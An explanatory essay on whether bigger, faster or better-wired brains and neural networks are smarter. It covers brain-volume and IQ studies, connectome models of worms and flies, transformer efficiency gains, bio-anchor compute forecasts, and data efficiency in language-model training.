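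Nave, Jung and colleagues (2019) registered their method for *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* in advance, so they could not pick the analysis with the most striking result. They used scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and adjusted for age, sex, height and genetic ancestry. Their 0.19 is a coefficient from that adjusted model, so its square only roughly estimates the share of variation in scores that brain volume explains. Adding brain volume to the model explained a further 2.1 per cent of the variation. An extra 100 cubic centimetres of brain was associated with a score 0.14 standard deviations higher, or about 2 IQ points.

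Cox, Ritchie and colleagues (2019), in *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, used data from the same project as Nave's team, so the two studies are not independent. Cox's team got a higher figure, probably in part because they combined four tests, whereas Nave's team relied mainly on one short test.

The correlation is real but doesn't establish that extra volume causes higher scores. Nave and colleagues note that mental activity may change the brain, and that people with larger brains may have had better schools or health care that the adjustments missed. Sex differences show how other features can offset volume. Men's brains are about 1.4 standard deviations larger than women's. If volume and scores were related between the sexes as Cox and colleagues found they were within each sex, men would score about 6 IQ points higher on average, but studies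 find little or no difference.

*When larger brains do not have more neurons* reports that among mice, individuals with larger brains don't necessarily have more neurons. If the same is true of people, scanner studies of brain volume don't measure the number of neurons.

### Quick people and quick animals

Nave's team also had data on reaction time. Participants saw pairs of symbols and responded as fast as they could when the two matched. Reaction time correlated at −0.37 with a general score for mental ability, so faster people tended to score higher, and speed accounted for about 14 per cent of the variation in scores. The general score included the reaction test, which strengthens the correlation, but the test was also unreliable, which weakens it. Reaction time had almost no correlation with brain volume (−0.02).

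A link of this kind is weak evidence that speed improves the quality of thought. The main intelligence test in the study gave people two minutes for 13 questions, and unattempted questions scored zero, so someone who reasoned no better than others but worked faster would have scored higher. Reaction times also include the time it takes to see the symbols and move a finger, and they vary among healthy people by much less than a factor of ten.

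Using brain scans, Emiliano Santarnecchi found in 2014 that people whose brain areas communicate through fewer intermediate areas had higher IQs. In 2009 Edward Bullmore and colleagues scanned 29 people and found that those whose brain areas communicated fastest and most directly had the best working memory. More direct wiring could give people an advantage without any faster neurons, though Scientific American presents both studies as evidence that fast communication helps.

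Small animals are the nearest living equivalent of Vinge's speeded-up dog. A lamp that flashes 100 times per second looks steady to people, but many flies can see it flicker. Signals cross a honeybee's brain in less than a hundredth of the time they take to cross an elephant's. Honeybees can also find their way through mazes and landscapes about as well as some mammals, but neither they nor flies are more intelligent overall than large mammals.

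Still, insects are not a fair test of whether speed can replace size. If brain mass roughly measures the number of parts and crossing time roughly measures speed, the honeybee's brain is five million times smaller than the elephant's but only 100 times faster, so its throughput is about 50,000 times lower. A fair test would compare brains with equal throughput, such as an elephant's and one a hundredth the size that ran 100 times as fast, but no animal has such a small, fast brain.

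### Why large brains are slow

In most mammals, species with more neurons also have larger ones, which pack less densely. The axons, the long fibres that carry signals from cell to cell, therefore have to cover longer distances. A thicker axon carries signals faster, but doubling its width doubles its energy use and raises its speed by only about 40 per cent. At that rate, making an axon ten times as fast requires more than 100 times the width and energy. Axons are thicker in larger brains, but not by enough to make up for the longer distances, so signals take longer to arrive.

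As brains get bigger, wiring also takes up a larger share of the space, because white matter, which is made up of axons, grows faster than grey matter. A cow has about 100 times as many neurons as a mouse, and if each were as well connected to the rest as a mouse's neurons are, the wiring would be unmanageable. Instead, large brains group neurons with related jobs into dense local clusters, with relatively few long connections between them. Mark Changizi, a theoretical neurobiologist, argues that the many specialised areas of a large brain are mostly a way of coping with this problem, not a sign of greater intelligence.

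Smaller neurons would shorten the distances signals travel, but noise limits how small they can be. A neuron makes its electrical pulses, or spikes, with proteins called ion channels, which open and close partly at random. A thick axon has enough channels for the errors to average out. In an axon 150 to 200 nanometres wide, a single channel opening by accident can set off a false spike. The thinnest axons in the brain probably produce about six false spikes per second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100.

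Primates and birds partly avoid the trade-off. In species with larger brains, most neurons are still small and connect locally, while a few large ones carry signals over long distances. If a rodent brain scaled up in the usual rodent pattern until it had as many neurons as a human brain, it would weigh 45 kilograms, compared with about 1.4 kilograms for a human brain.

This makes the effects of size and speed hard to separate. The elephant has fewer cortical neurons than a human and longer delays between them, and either could limit its intelligence. Parrots have many neurons packed close together, so both the number of neurons and the short delays between them may contribute to their abilities. Gerhard Roth, who reviewed the evidence with Ursula Dicke in 2005, says that intelligence correlates tightly only with the number of cortical neurons and the speed of their activity taken together.

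The human brain is 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses 20 per cent of its energy at rest. Great apes, with 20 to 40 billion neurons in the whole brain, may spend up to eight hours a day looking for food. Herculano-Houzel thinks that humans could sustain 86 billion neurons only because cooking let them get more energy from their food. Humans have the most cortical neurons of any primate, but if this is right, they also had control of fire and more of the day free for other things, so their achievements are not a clean measure of what the neurons add.

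### Breeding a bigger brain

Selective breeding is the closest researchers have come to changing brain size on purpose. They bred guppies for brains that were large for their bodies, and *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes* reports that the number of neurons rose too. This is better evidence than comparing species, because the two groups of fish share recent ancestors and live in the same conditions. But breeding can alter other traits along with brain size, and the difference between the groups was far less than tenfold.

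Growing conditions also affect brain size and neuron count. *Larger Fish Have Larger Brains With More Neurons* describes fish raised in separate groups under different conditions. Groups of larger fish had larger brains with more neurons, but within a group the larger individuals did not.

No experimenter has made a brain ten times as large, or ten times as fast, and left everything else about the animal unchanged. The speed experiment has a clear meaning, since every signal would arrive in a tenth of the time. The size experiment has no clear meaning, because the experimenter would have to choose what each extra neuron connected to.

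## What the wiring contributes when the components are the same

Vinge allowed that his speeded-up dog might do better if someone "cleverly rewired" its mind first. The rewired dog would keep its old neurons, so anything it gained would come from how they connect. For machines, Vinge expected the software to be harder than the hardware. He thought devising the software for a human-level mind would probably take many false starts, and would succeed only after builders had hardware substantially more powerful than the brain.

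People use "wiring" for three things, and someone can have one of them without the others:

- the general design, such as the number of layers in a network, or the areas of a brain and the types of cell that connect to one another
- the exact connections, a complete list of which unit connects to which
- the strength and dynamics of each connection, meaning how much it excites or inhibits the receiving unit, how quickly it acts, and how it changes with experience

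A short program specifies an artificial network's design and connections, and the weights are the connection strengths. A microscope can reveal the connections in a brain, but it gives only rough clues to their strengths.

### Three units and six weights

In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the neuron as a logic device that is either on or off. A historian quoted in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) calls this "complete rubbish" as an account of nervous systems, but such units are good for showing what weights do.

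The example uses three units, A, B and C. A and B each receive the same two inputs, which can be on (1) or off (0), and C receives the outputs of A and B. Each unit turns on if the weighted sum of its inputs is at least 1. Only the weights change in the table.

| Weights into A | Weights into B | Weights into C | C turns on when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | at least one input is on |
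| 1, 0 | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | both inputs are on |
| 1, −1 | −1, 1 | 1, 1 | exactly one input is on |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, −1 | never |

In the third row, if only the first input is on, A gets a total of 1 and turns on, B gets −1 and stays off, and C turns on. If both inputs are on, A and B each get 1 − 1 = 0, so all three units stay off.

If every weight can be −1, 0 or 1, there are 3⁶ = 729 possible networks. In 506 of them, C never turns on. Only four detect that both inputs are on, and only two detect that exactly one is. All 729 use the same units and do six multiplications in the same time.

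The reference network needs the same memory and does the same number of multiplications per second whether its 500 billion weights are trained or random. An untrained language model with 100,000 possible tokens gives each a probability of about 1 in 100,000, which is a loss of 11.5, compared with about 1.94 for Chinchilla after training. Because memory and FLOP/s don't distinguish a trained network from an untrained one, hardware parity can't be enough for ability.

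### Copying a worm

One way to get good wiring without working it out is to copy an animal's. The roundworm *C. elegans* seems the easiest place to start because it is a millimetre long and has 302 neurons by the usual count. In 1986, after 15 years of work, researchers published a map of its connections, or connectome, with about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 direct electrical links between cells, and 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles. The whole list would fit in about 30 kilobytes, half the memory of the computer the mapmakers tried to use in the 1970s before they gave up and traced the neurons with coloured pens.

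Forty years later, no model reproduces the worm's full range of behavior, which includes sleeping, learning which smells go with food, and changing its search pattern when food disappears. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews the attempts. OpenWorm, which volunteers and scientists began in 2011, can produce basic crawling. In the version the report describes, signals pass from the simulated neurons to the simulated body but not back, and following smells and learning are still goals. BAAIWorm, from 2024, uses feedback from its surroundings and moves in a realistic zigzag.

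Lack of computing power can't explain this. The 1986 map shows which neurons connect but little about what the connections do. Electron microscopes reveal few of the molecules that determine whether a synapse excites or inhibits, or how strongly. A 2019 version of the map estimated strength by counting how many slices of tissue each synapse ran through. The neurons are also poorly understood. Many of them send smoothly varying signals instead of spikes, and researchers have recorded so few of their ion channels directly that OpenWorm has to borrow values from other animals.

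The map also omits signals that don't travel through synapses. Neurons release neuropeptides, small molecules that drift to other cells, and the worm has more than 300 kinds. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* is a draft map of this "wireless" network, which is dense and has several hubs that biologists had hardly studied. In larger brains, related chemicals can change, within seconds or minutes, how whole regions respond. The neurobiologist Mac Shine told Quanta Magazine, "You would have no idea where to put that in a neural network."

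In 2023, researchers tested the map directly by using light to activate worm neurons one at a time and measuring the responses of others across 23,433 pairs. *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* reports that signals did not flow as the anatomy predicted, partly because neuropeptides can carry them in seconds.

Other modellers start from recordings of activity and fit the missing values. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* does this for the neurons that control forward and backward crawling. One group trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead but did not model behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that recordings are limited too, with the best ones covering about half of the worm's neurons at once.

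The worm's history is evidence that a list of connections does not fully describe the wiring. It is weaker evidence against the whole idea of copying a brain, though people sometimes cite it as a failure of that idea.

### Copying a fly

A very simple model of the fruit fly's brain has done surprisingly well. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated 127,400 neurons using a connectome with about 50 million synapses. Every neuron follows the same rule. Incoming spikes raise or lower its voltage, the voltage leaks away over time, and the neuron fires when it reaches a threshold. The strength of a connection is its number of synapses multiplied by a constant that is the same for all connections. Whether a neuron excites or inhibits others depends on which chemical it is predicted to release.

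When the team activated the neurons that taste sugar, a motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube, fired in all 100 simulations. When they shuffled the strengths among the connections, keeping the neurons and the overall mix of strengths the same, it fired in only 1 of 100. This is close to a pure test of wiring, though it covers only one reflex. Other arrangements might also work, but random ones almost never did.

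The team also tested the model against living flies, using light to activate 106 types of neuron. The model had predicted that 11 types would make the proboscis extend, and 10 did. It had predicted that the other 95 would have no effect, but 4 of them did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent. Predicting no effect for every type would have scored 87 per cent, so a fairer summary is that the model found 10 of the 14 effective types, with one false positive. Of all 164 predictions that the team could test, 91 per cent were correct, or 84 per cent excluding this experiment.

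Some of the model's successes depended on the network as a whole. Two groups of touch-sensing neurons in the antennae connect to the same neuron in the grooming circuit, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. Judging by those counts alone, both groups should activate that neuron. The model predicted that only the first group would do so strongly, and recordings confirmed it. In the model, three inhibitory neurons cancel out the second group's effect.

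The model's errors have understandable causes. All its neurons are silent at rest, so an inhibitory neuron has nothing to inhibit unless something else is active. Its predictions were also wrong for a type of neuron that seems to rely on neuropeptides.

### The same connections with different strengths

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, asked how much the connections alone determine. Their model of the fly's motion-detecting circuits has 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. A map of the fly's wiring fixed which neurons connected to which and how many synapses each connection had. The team found the remaining 734 numbers, such as how fast each type of cell responds and how strong its synapses are, by training the model to detect motion in film clips. Without the map, they would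 have had to find well over a million.

They trained 50 copies and compared them with earlier recordings from real flies. Together, the copies correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds more to brightening or to darkening, and identified the cells known to respond to movement in particular directions. When the researchers kept the map but set the 734 numbers at random, the model still got brightening and darkening right but predicted poorly which cells detect direction. When they instead trained a model that had only a list of which cell types connect, most of its predictions were poor. Both the exact connections and their strengths therefore mattered in this circuit.

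One type of cell in a real fly responds to upward movement. In some trained copies it did the same, in others it responded to downward movement, and in a third group it had no preferred direction. The three groups' average errors on the motion task were within about 1 per cent of one another, although the group with the correct direction did best. So even after training, one map allowed at least three mechanisms that worked about equally well. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* describes theoretical work that reached the same conclusion, and adds that recording from a few neurons can be enough to choose between the possible mechanisms.

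Lappalainen and colleagues think sparse connections helped them, because each missing connection is one less strength to guess. They tested this on artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, by copying only which units were connected in a trained network and then training the copy to find the strengths. When the original had 10 per cent of its possible connections, the activity of matching units in the two networks correlated at 0.85. With 80 per cent, the correlation fell to 0.38. If the copy also started from rough estimates of the strengths, the correlation stayed above 0.9 however dense the connections were.

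### Flies with bodies

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks to food, stops to groom and then eats. The company had announced it as an "uploaded" fly brain, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the fly more modestly, as a combination of Shiu's brain model, Lappalainen's visual model and an existing simulated body with 87 joints.

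The brain model controls the simulated fly's direction and speed through a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands out of the brain, while separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. The engineers chose by hand how much each command neuron affects movements such as turning. Activity in the visual model has little influence on what the fly does, and learning and hunger are largely missing. The company itself warns against treating the fly as proof that structure alone is enough to recover behaviour.

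Two weeks after the announcement, another group showed that a network based on the worm's connectome could control a simulated fly body. A worm has no legs, so its connectome can't contain the wiring for walking on six legs, and the trained parts of the system must have supplied the ability to walk. A realistic walk is therefore weak evidence that a copied brain is controlling the body.

The maps have kept improving. In September 2026 the journal *Cell* published a connectome of a male fly with 166,700 neurons, including the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. The work took ten years and included 44 person-years of manual checking, according to 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞* (2026). Two days after publication, a graduate student working with GPT-6 Astra was using the network to steer a fly in the game Minecraft.

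Many similar demonstrations followed. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked at those with available code and found that most did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. A fly that played a rhythm game had been overtrained on one song and barely used its vision. Other projects put a flexible trained network on top of the connectome, which made the connectome "beside the point".

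### Hardware for a mouse, but no map

For mammals, computing hardware has advanced further than maps of the brain's wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple simulation of a mouse brain needs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. One Rubin chip can do 350 times that much arithmetic, and seven have enough memory, although links between chips could still slow the simulation down. But the largest detailed map of a mouse brain covers one cubic millimetre, about 0.2 per cent of the whole. It has around 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons.

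The largest human map is about the same size, roughly a millionth of the brain. Its makers had fully checked 104 of about 16,000 neurons. Images of a whole human brain at the necessary resolution would take at least 2 billion terabytes. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are bigger and harder to trace.

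Researchers have nevertheless run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, using simplified neurons, to test whether computers could handle them. Because there is no map of a human brain's wiring to copy, they have to connect the neurons by general rules. Nobody expects such a simulation to hold a conversation, since it is very nearly the warehouse of brain-equivalent parts described in the wiring objection.

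Zanichelli and colleagues reserve the word "emulation" for a model that behaves like a brain because it works the same way internally, and use "simulation" for one that only matches a brain's outputs. They rated existing models on ten features, including the accuracy of the connections, learning and chemical signalling, and none scored highly on all ten. They expect wiring maps to keep growing faster than recordings of activity, which would make a method for inferring connection strengths from structure especially valuable. They estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, which may partly explain the slow progress.

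### What better design is worth

Researchers can measure the contribution of the general design more cleanly in artificial networks, because they can train two designs on the same text with the same amount of computation. They express the result as a compute-equivalent gain. If the old design needs 10¹⁹ training operations to reach a given loss and the new one needs 10¹⁸, the gain is 10.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used results from hundreds of published models to estimate a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, which includes better training methods as well as better networks. It estimated that the transformer contributed a gain of about sevenfold. Because gains multiply, that is about a fifth of the total (five sevenfold gains in a row make about 17,000).

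Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce the total gain by experiment, adding and removing improvements one at a time. Most gave a gain of less than a factor of 2. The gains also overlapped, so at small scale all the tested changes together gave a factor of 7.9, rather than the 21.7 expected from multiplying the separate gains.

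The exception was the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size memory. This gain grew with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending the curves gives a 77-fold gain at 2017 training budgets and a 352-fold gain at 2023 budgets. On that estimate, a builder who kept the old design in 2023 would have needed 352 times the hardware, or the same hardware for 352 times as long.

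The larger figures are uncertain. The biggest transformer in these experiments had 29 million weights, and Chinchilla has about 2,400 times as many. Extrapolating that far turns a small error in the slope of either curve into a large one. Developers have also spent years learning how to train large transformers, and the same effort might have improved LSTMs. It is more certain that the gap grows within the tested range.

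Design and hardware are partly complementary. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, with a small budget of 10¹⁶ operations, better algorithms may have given only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would give over ten years. A design whose advantage appears only at large scale is also hard to discover on small machines, because researchers might try it, see little benefit and drop it.

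### Whether different designs end up alike

Some evidence suggests that design matters much less than this. Gundlach and colleagues cite several studies in which networks with different architectures improved at nearly the same rate as they grew. In their own experiments, a transformer without four of the standard improvements made since 2017 stayed behind a modern one by a roughly constant margin as both grew. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* points out that transformers are powerful even though they lack the brain's internal dynamics and can't tell time. The neuroscientist Ev Fedorenko and colleagues have found that different trained networks can show similar activity, which can also resemble activity in the human brain. If many designs lead to similar results, builders don't need to copy the brain's design.

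That conclusion is reasonable about the general design, though the LSTM shows that not every design keeps up. The comparisons also tend to involve designs that had already worked well, since researchers seldom scale up the ones that fail early. But every network in them had been trained. Before training, they were all about equally useless, and shuffling the weights of any of them would make it useless again, so a network needs the right weights even when many designs would work.

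Brains may differ in how much of that work they inherit. Mineault notes that connectomes look much alike from fly to fly and that wiring drives most of what a fly does, whereas learning has a much larger role in the mammalian cortex. Someone who built a perfect copy of a newborn mammal's brain would therefore still have to teach it much of what an adult can do.

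## Wiring found by training, and what it costs

The people who build language models don't know what the weights should be, but they know how to run a search that finds usable ones. Language models are therefore a counterexample to the assumption behind the wiring objection, that whoever assembles the components must know how to connect them. The search needs training data, and it takes far more computation than a single use of the finished network. A machine fast enough to run a brain-like network may be much too slow to train one.

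### The search, step by step

The main stage of training a language model goes like this:

1. The builders choose an architecture and set the weights to small random numbers.
2. The network reads a passage of text and gives every possible next token a probability.
3. The training program looks at which token actually came next and calculates the loss.
4. The program works backwards through the layers, calculating for each weight how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. This step is called backpropagation.
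5. It moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 with more text, many thousands of times.

A network with one weight is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the network multiplies its input by *w*, the input is 2 and the right answer is 6. The loss is the square of the error, and each step moves *w* by 0.05 times the slope of the loss:

- *w* = 1: output 2, loss 16, slope −16
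- *w* = 1 + 0.05 × 16 = 1.8: output 3.6, loss 5.76, slope −9.6
- *w* = 1.8 + 0.05 × 9.6 = 2.28: output 4.56, loss 2.07

Further steps bring *w* close to 3, the correct weight. The program didn't need to be given that weight, but somebody had to supply the 6.

Backpropagation makes the search affordable. Chinchilla has 70 billion weights, so testing a small change to each one separately would take 70 billion extra passes through the network for every step. Backpropagation finds all the slopes at once, for about twice the arithmetic of one ordinary pass. Training therefore costs about 6 FLOP per weight per token, and Chinchilla's total was:

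- 6 × 70 billion weights × 1.4 trillion tokens = 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP

People still have to supply the architecture, the objective (what counts as a low loss) and the data. The data contains a great deal of knowledge, because books and web pages include proofs, arguments and working programs written by people whose own wiring already worked. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* points out that AI's first human-level research will draw on a large body of human writing about transformers, and that no comparable body of writing will exist for techniques that AI discovers itself.

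Later stages of training use reinforcement learning. The model makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at a task, a program or a judge scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. This works only if the model already has some chance of succeeding. According to *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), developers therefore also pay for huge numbers of worked examples from hundreds of experts or more for each skill, including specialists in tidying up Word documents.

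### A lifetime's worth of operations

A brain learns while it runs, so one way to price its training is to count everything it does while growing up. With Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s:

- 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 30 years × 31.6 million seconds per year = 9.5 × 10²³, or about 10²⁴ FLOP

Chinchilla's training took about 6 × 10²³ operations. One Rubin chip at its full four-bit rate could do 10²⁴ operations in 11 months, although real training runs rarely get close to the full rate and often need more than four bits per number.

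The largest training runs are far past this point. In mid-2026, the research organisation Epoch AI listed Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 lifetimes. Developers keep the totals for most of their leading models secret, but the computation used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold per year since 2020. If that growth continued after Grok 4's release, the largest run by December 2026 would be around 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 5,000 lifetimes.

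These ratios are as uncertain as the estimates of the brain's computing speed. Carlsmith's mechanistic range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s implies 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP over a lifetime, so Grok 4's training used between 5 and 50,000 lifetimes' worth of computation. Dettmers's estimate of 10²¹ FLOP/s implies 10³⁰ FLOP over a lifetime, more than 100 times what any training run has used.

On the central estimate, though, developers have used hundreds of times as many operations on one model as a human brain performs in a lifetime, without producing something that learns like a person. Either their search is much less efficient than the brain's, or the brain starts with much of the work already done.

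### Cotra's two anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used both possibilities to forecast when developers could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI whose impact is at least as great as the Industrial Revolution's. Her draft report estimated the cost of the training run with 2020 methods by comparing it with several biological quantities, which she called anchors. Epoch AI gives the details in a 2022 summary.

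The lifetime anchor assumes that training takes about as much computation as one brain performs from birth to age 32. Cotra's median was 10²⁸ FLOP, ten thousand times the simple product above. One reason for the higher figure is that the things people build are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. Another is that a much lower estimate would have made it quite likely that a training run the size of AlphaStar's could already produce transformative AI.

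The evolution anchor assumes that builders must repeat the whole search that produced the brain. Cotra supposed that about 10²¹ animals with neurons were alive at any one time, and that the average one did as much computation as a nematode worm. The total came to about 10⁴¹ FLOP. If neurons have existed for 600 million years, or 1.9 × 10¹⁶ seconds, this is about 5,000 operations per second per animal, or roughly one per second for each chemical synapse in the nematode *C. elegans*.

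The two estimates differ by a factor of 10 trillion. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of 5 per cent and the evolution anchor 10 per cent. She gave most of the weight to three estimates in between, from 10³² to 10³⁷ FLOP, which combined the brain's speed with the amount of data that artificial networks seemed to need.

One objection to the lifetime anchor is that a newborn's brain isn't a random network, so leaving out evolution's contribution makes the estimate of training compute too low. Google's PaLM supports this. Training it in 2022 took 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than the simple lifetime product, yet it was far less capable than an adult.

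The evolution anchor, by contrast, is probably too high. Natural selection changes genes at random and filters them only by whether an animal left descendants, whereas backpropagation calculates a useful change for every weight at every step. Most of those worms' computation also went into staying alive, not into testing better brains. On the other hand, the total covers only the animals' nervous systems, and rerunning evolution would also require simulating their environment.

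Yudkowsky rejected the method itself. In his view, we can learn little about the resources one process needs from what a very different process uses. A brain runs on 20 watts, for example, but nobody would forecast human-level AI for the year in which computers first use 20 watts. He also expected new methods to make any such calculation obsolete.

The calculation has so far survived better than he expected, but one of its inputs was badly wrong. Cotra assumed that the computation needed would halve every two to three years as methods improved. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, reports that efficiency has instead roughly tripled every year. Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, and admitted spending the least time on this part of the model.

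A threefold yearly gain changes the price a lot:

- lifetime anchor: 10²⁸ FLOP ÷ 3⁶ = about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026
- evolution anchor: 10⁴¹ FLOP ÷ 3⁶ = about 1.4 × 10³⁸ FLOP in 2026

Grok 4's training run used more than 30 times the computation in the reduced lifetime estimate. The evolution estimate is still about 10¹¹ times more computation than anybody can use. This adjustment is crude, because no single rate applies to every task and scale, but it shows how quickly an estimate made in 2020 went out of date. Individual developers also report large savings. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a model that matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open model, with about a fiftieth of the computation.

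### A genome too small for the wiring

How much of the search evolution did for each newborn depends partly on how much a genome can hold. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that the human genome is far too small to list the brain's connections:

- genome: 3 billion letters × 2 bits each = 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 750 megabytes
- wiring: 10¹⁴ synapses × 37 bits to name one target among 10¹¹ neurons = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 460,000 gigabytes

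The list would be about 600,000 times as long as the genome, even without the connection strengths. But the worm's genome has room to specify every connection, since it holds about 25 megabytes and the worm's connection list takes up about 30 kilobytes.

This argument rules out a genome that specifies an arbitrary connection for each synapse, so people must inherit rules for growing a brain and for changing it afterwards. It doesn't prove that human wiring comes mostly from experience, because a short rule such as "connect each cell to its nearest neighbours" could wire a trillion cells.

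Those rules may contribute a great deal to an animal's abilities. Zador stressed that many animals behave competently soon after birth, with little time to learn, and concluded that AI researchers should pay more attention to inherited structure. *The data black hole at the center of AI* gives learning a larger role. In its account, evolution found something like the settings and objectives of the training run, while the counterpart of the weights develops during each person's life. The human genome could not store even the weights of a current model. Kimi K3's weights take up 1,500 gigabytes, as much as 2,000 human genomes.

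On both readings, builders have less to discover than the wiring objection suggests. Whatever evolution contributed to human learning fits in the genome's 750 megabytes, which also hold the instructions for the rest of the body. But a short set of instructions can still be very hard to find, as the slowness of Levin's universal search shows.

### Two hundred million words

The biggest known difference between the two kinds of learning is in the amount of data. *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words per hour:

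- 2,000 words × 16 waking hours × 365 days × 18 years = about 210 million words

Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A model trained on 30 trillion tokens gets 150,000 times as much language as a person has encountered by age 18.

Chinchilla makes a good comparison because its training took about as many operations as a human lifetime:

| | Chinchilla | A person |
|---|---|---|
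| Operations | 6 × 10²³ | about 10²⁴ over 30 years |
| Connections | 70 billion weights | at least 100 trillion synapses |
| Language | 1.4 trillion tokens | about 200 million words by adulthood |

For roughly the same total computation, the person has at least 1,400 times as many connections as the artificial network and gets about one seven-thousandth as much language. If the brain estimates are right, builders have been using computation to train networks much smaller than the brain on enormous amounts of text.

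People also see, touch and move. Counting this sensory input might raise a childhood's total to between 10 billion and several hundred billion tokens, which would close much of the gap. But people who are born blind or deaf get much less sensory input and are just as intelligent. Deaf people who communicate by signing and reading also take in fewer than 200 million words.

Another reply is that people bring prior knowledge to a new task, while a fresh network starts from nothing. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues redrew a simple video game so that its ladders, monsters and keys were unrecognizable. People needed less than two minutes to finish the original and more than twenty to finish the redrawn version. Prior knowledge therefore partly explains why people learn a game faster than untrained networks. It doesn't explain why a model already trained on most of the internet still needs so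 many examples of a new skill. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and even if the 16 years before that count as training, self-driving cars have needed at least a thousand times as much data.

Poor data efficiency may not matter much to a developer. No person could read every public computer program before writing one, but a developer can train a model on them once and then run it for billions of conversations. The inefficiency becomes a problem where there is no large body of examples, as in robotics or a newly invented field.

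### More weights for the same text

Under the 2022 scaling law, the brain's size can explain only a small part of why it needs so much less data than a language model. Chinchilla's limited size added 0.083 to its loss, and its limited text added 0.163. An infinitely large network would have no size loss, so it could match Chinchilla's overall loss with a text loss of 0.246, which would require about a quarter of the text. *The data black hole at the center of AI* puts the saving at about tenfold for a network with the best balance of size and text, and concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve.

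That law describes networks trained on each passage once. When text is scarce, developers can repeat it, but a network trained on the same passages too many times starts to memorise them and gets worse at predicting new ones. This is called overfitting, and with ordinary settings it is worse in larger networks. Faster hardware alone therefore doesn't make up for a shortage of text. A chip ten times as fast allows ten times as many passes over the same text, but the extra passes eventually cause overfitting.

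Researchers have found ways to get more from the same amount of text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) describes an experiment with 200 million training tokens, about as many as the words a person encounters in childhood. The researchers used much stronger weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero and discourages memorising. With weight decay tuned to each network's size, larger networks did better again. Training several networks separately and averaging their predictions (ensembling) helped even more. The researchers estimated that the standard method would have needed about five times as much text to match the combined methods.

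Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), at the company Q Labs, took this further in *q0*. They trained networks of 1.8 billion weights on 100 million tokens, in two training runs, and saved a copy from each run after every second pass through the text, 128 copies in all. Between copies, they raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, then lowered it so that the copies would differ. After an initial period, each copy learned partly from the text and partly by imitating the previous copy's probabilities. They then used text left out of training to decide how much each copy should count in the average.

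After 256 passes in total, this reached a loss of 3.003, compared with 3.048 for eight separately trained networks that used the same number of passes. With 960 passes the loss fell to 2.987. Mandal and colleagues calculate that an ordinary training method would have needed 12.9 times as much text to do as well. The benefit on exams was small, with an average accuracy on three tests of 66.0 per cent, compared with 64.4 for the eight separate networks. The margin of error was about one point on each test.

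Averaging many copies also makes a network bigger in practice, because you have to store and run every copy. The 128 copies hold 230 billion weights in total. Sixteen copies did nearly as well, but even they need 29 billion weights to make better use of 100 million tokens. A fast machine could run the copies in turn if it had enough memory to store them all.

*Towards Universal Data-Efficient Pretraining* (Satheesh, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach beyond English text, to written codes for molecules, DNA and crystals. One training run with repeated data matched ordinary models that had seen up to 56 times as much distinct data for molecules, and 24 times as much for DNA and crystals.

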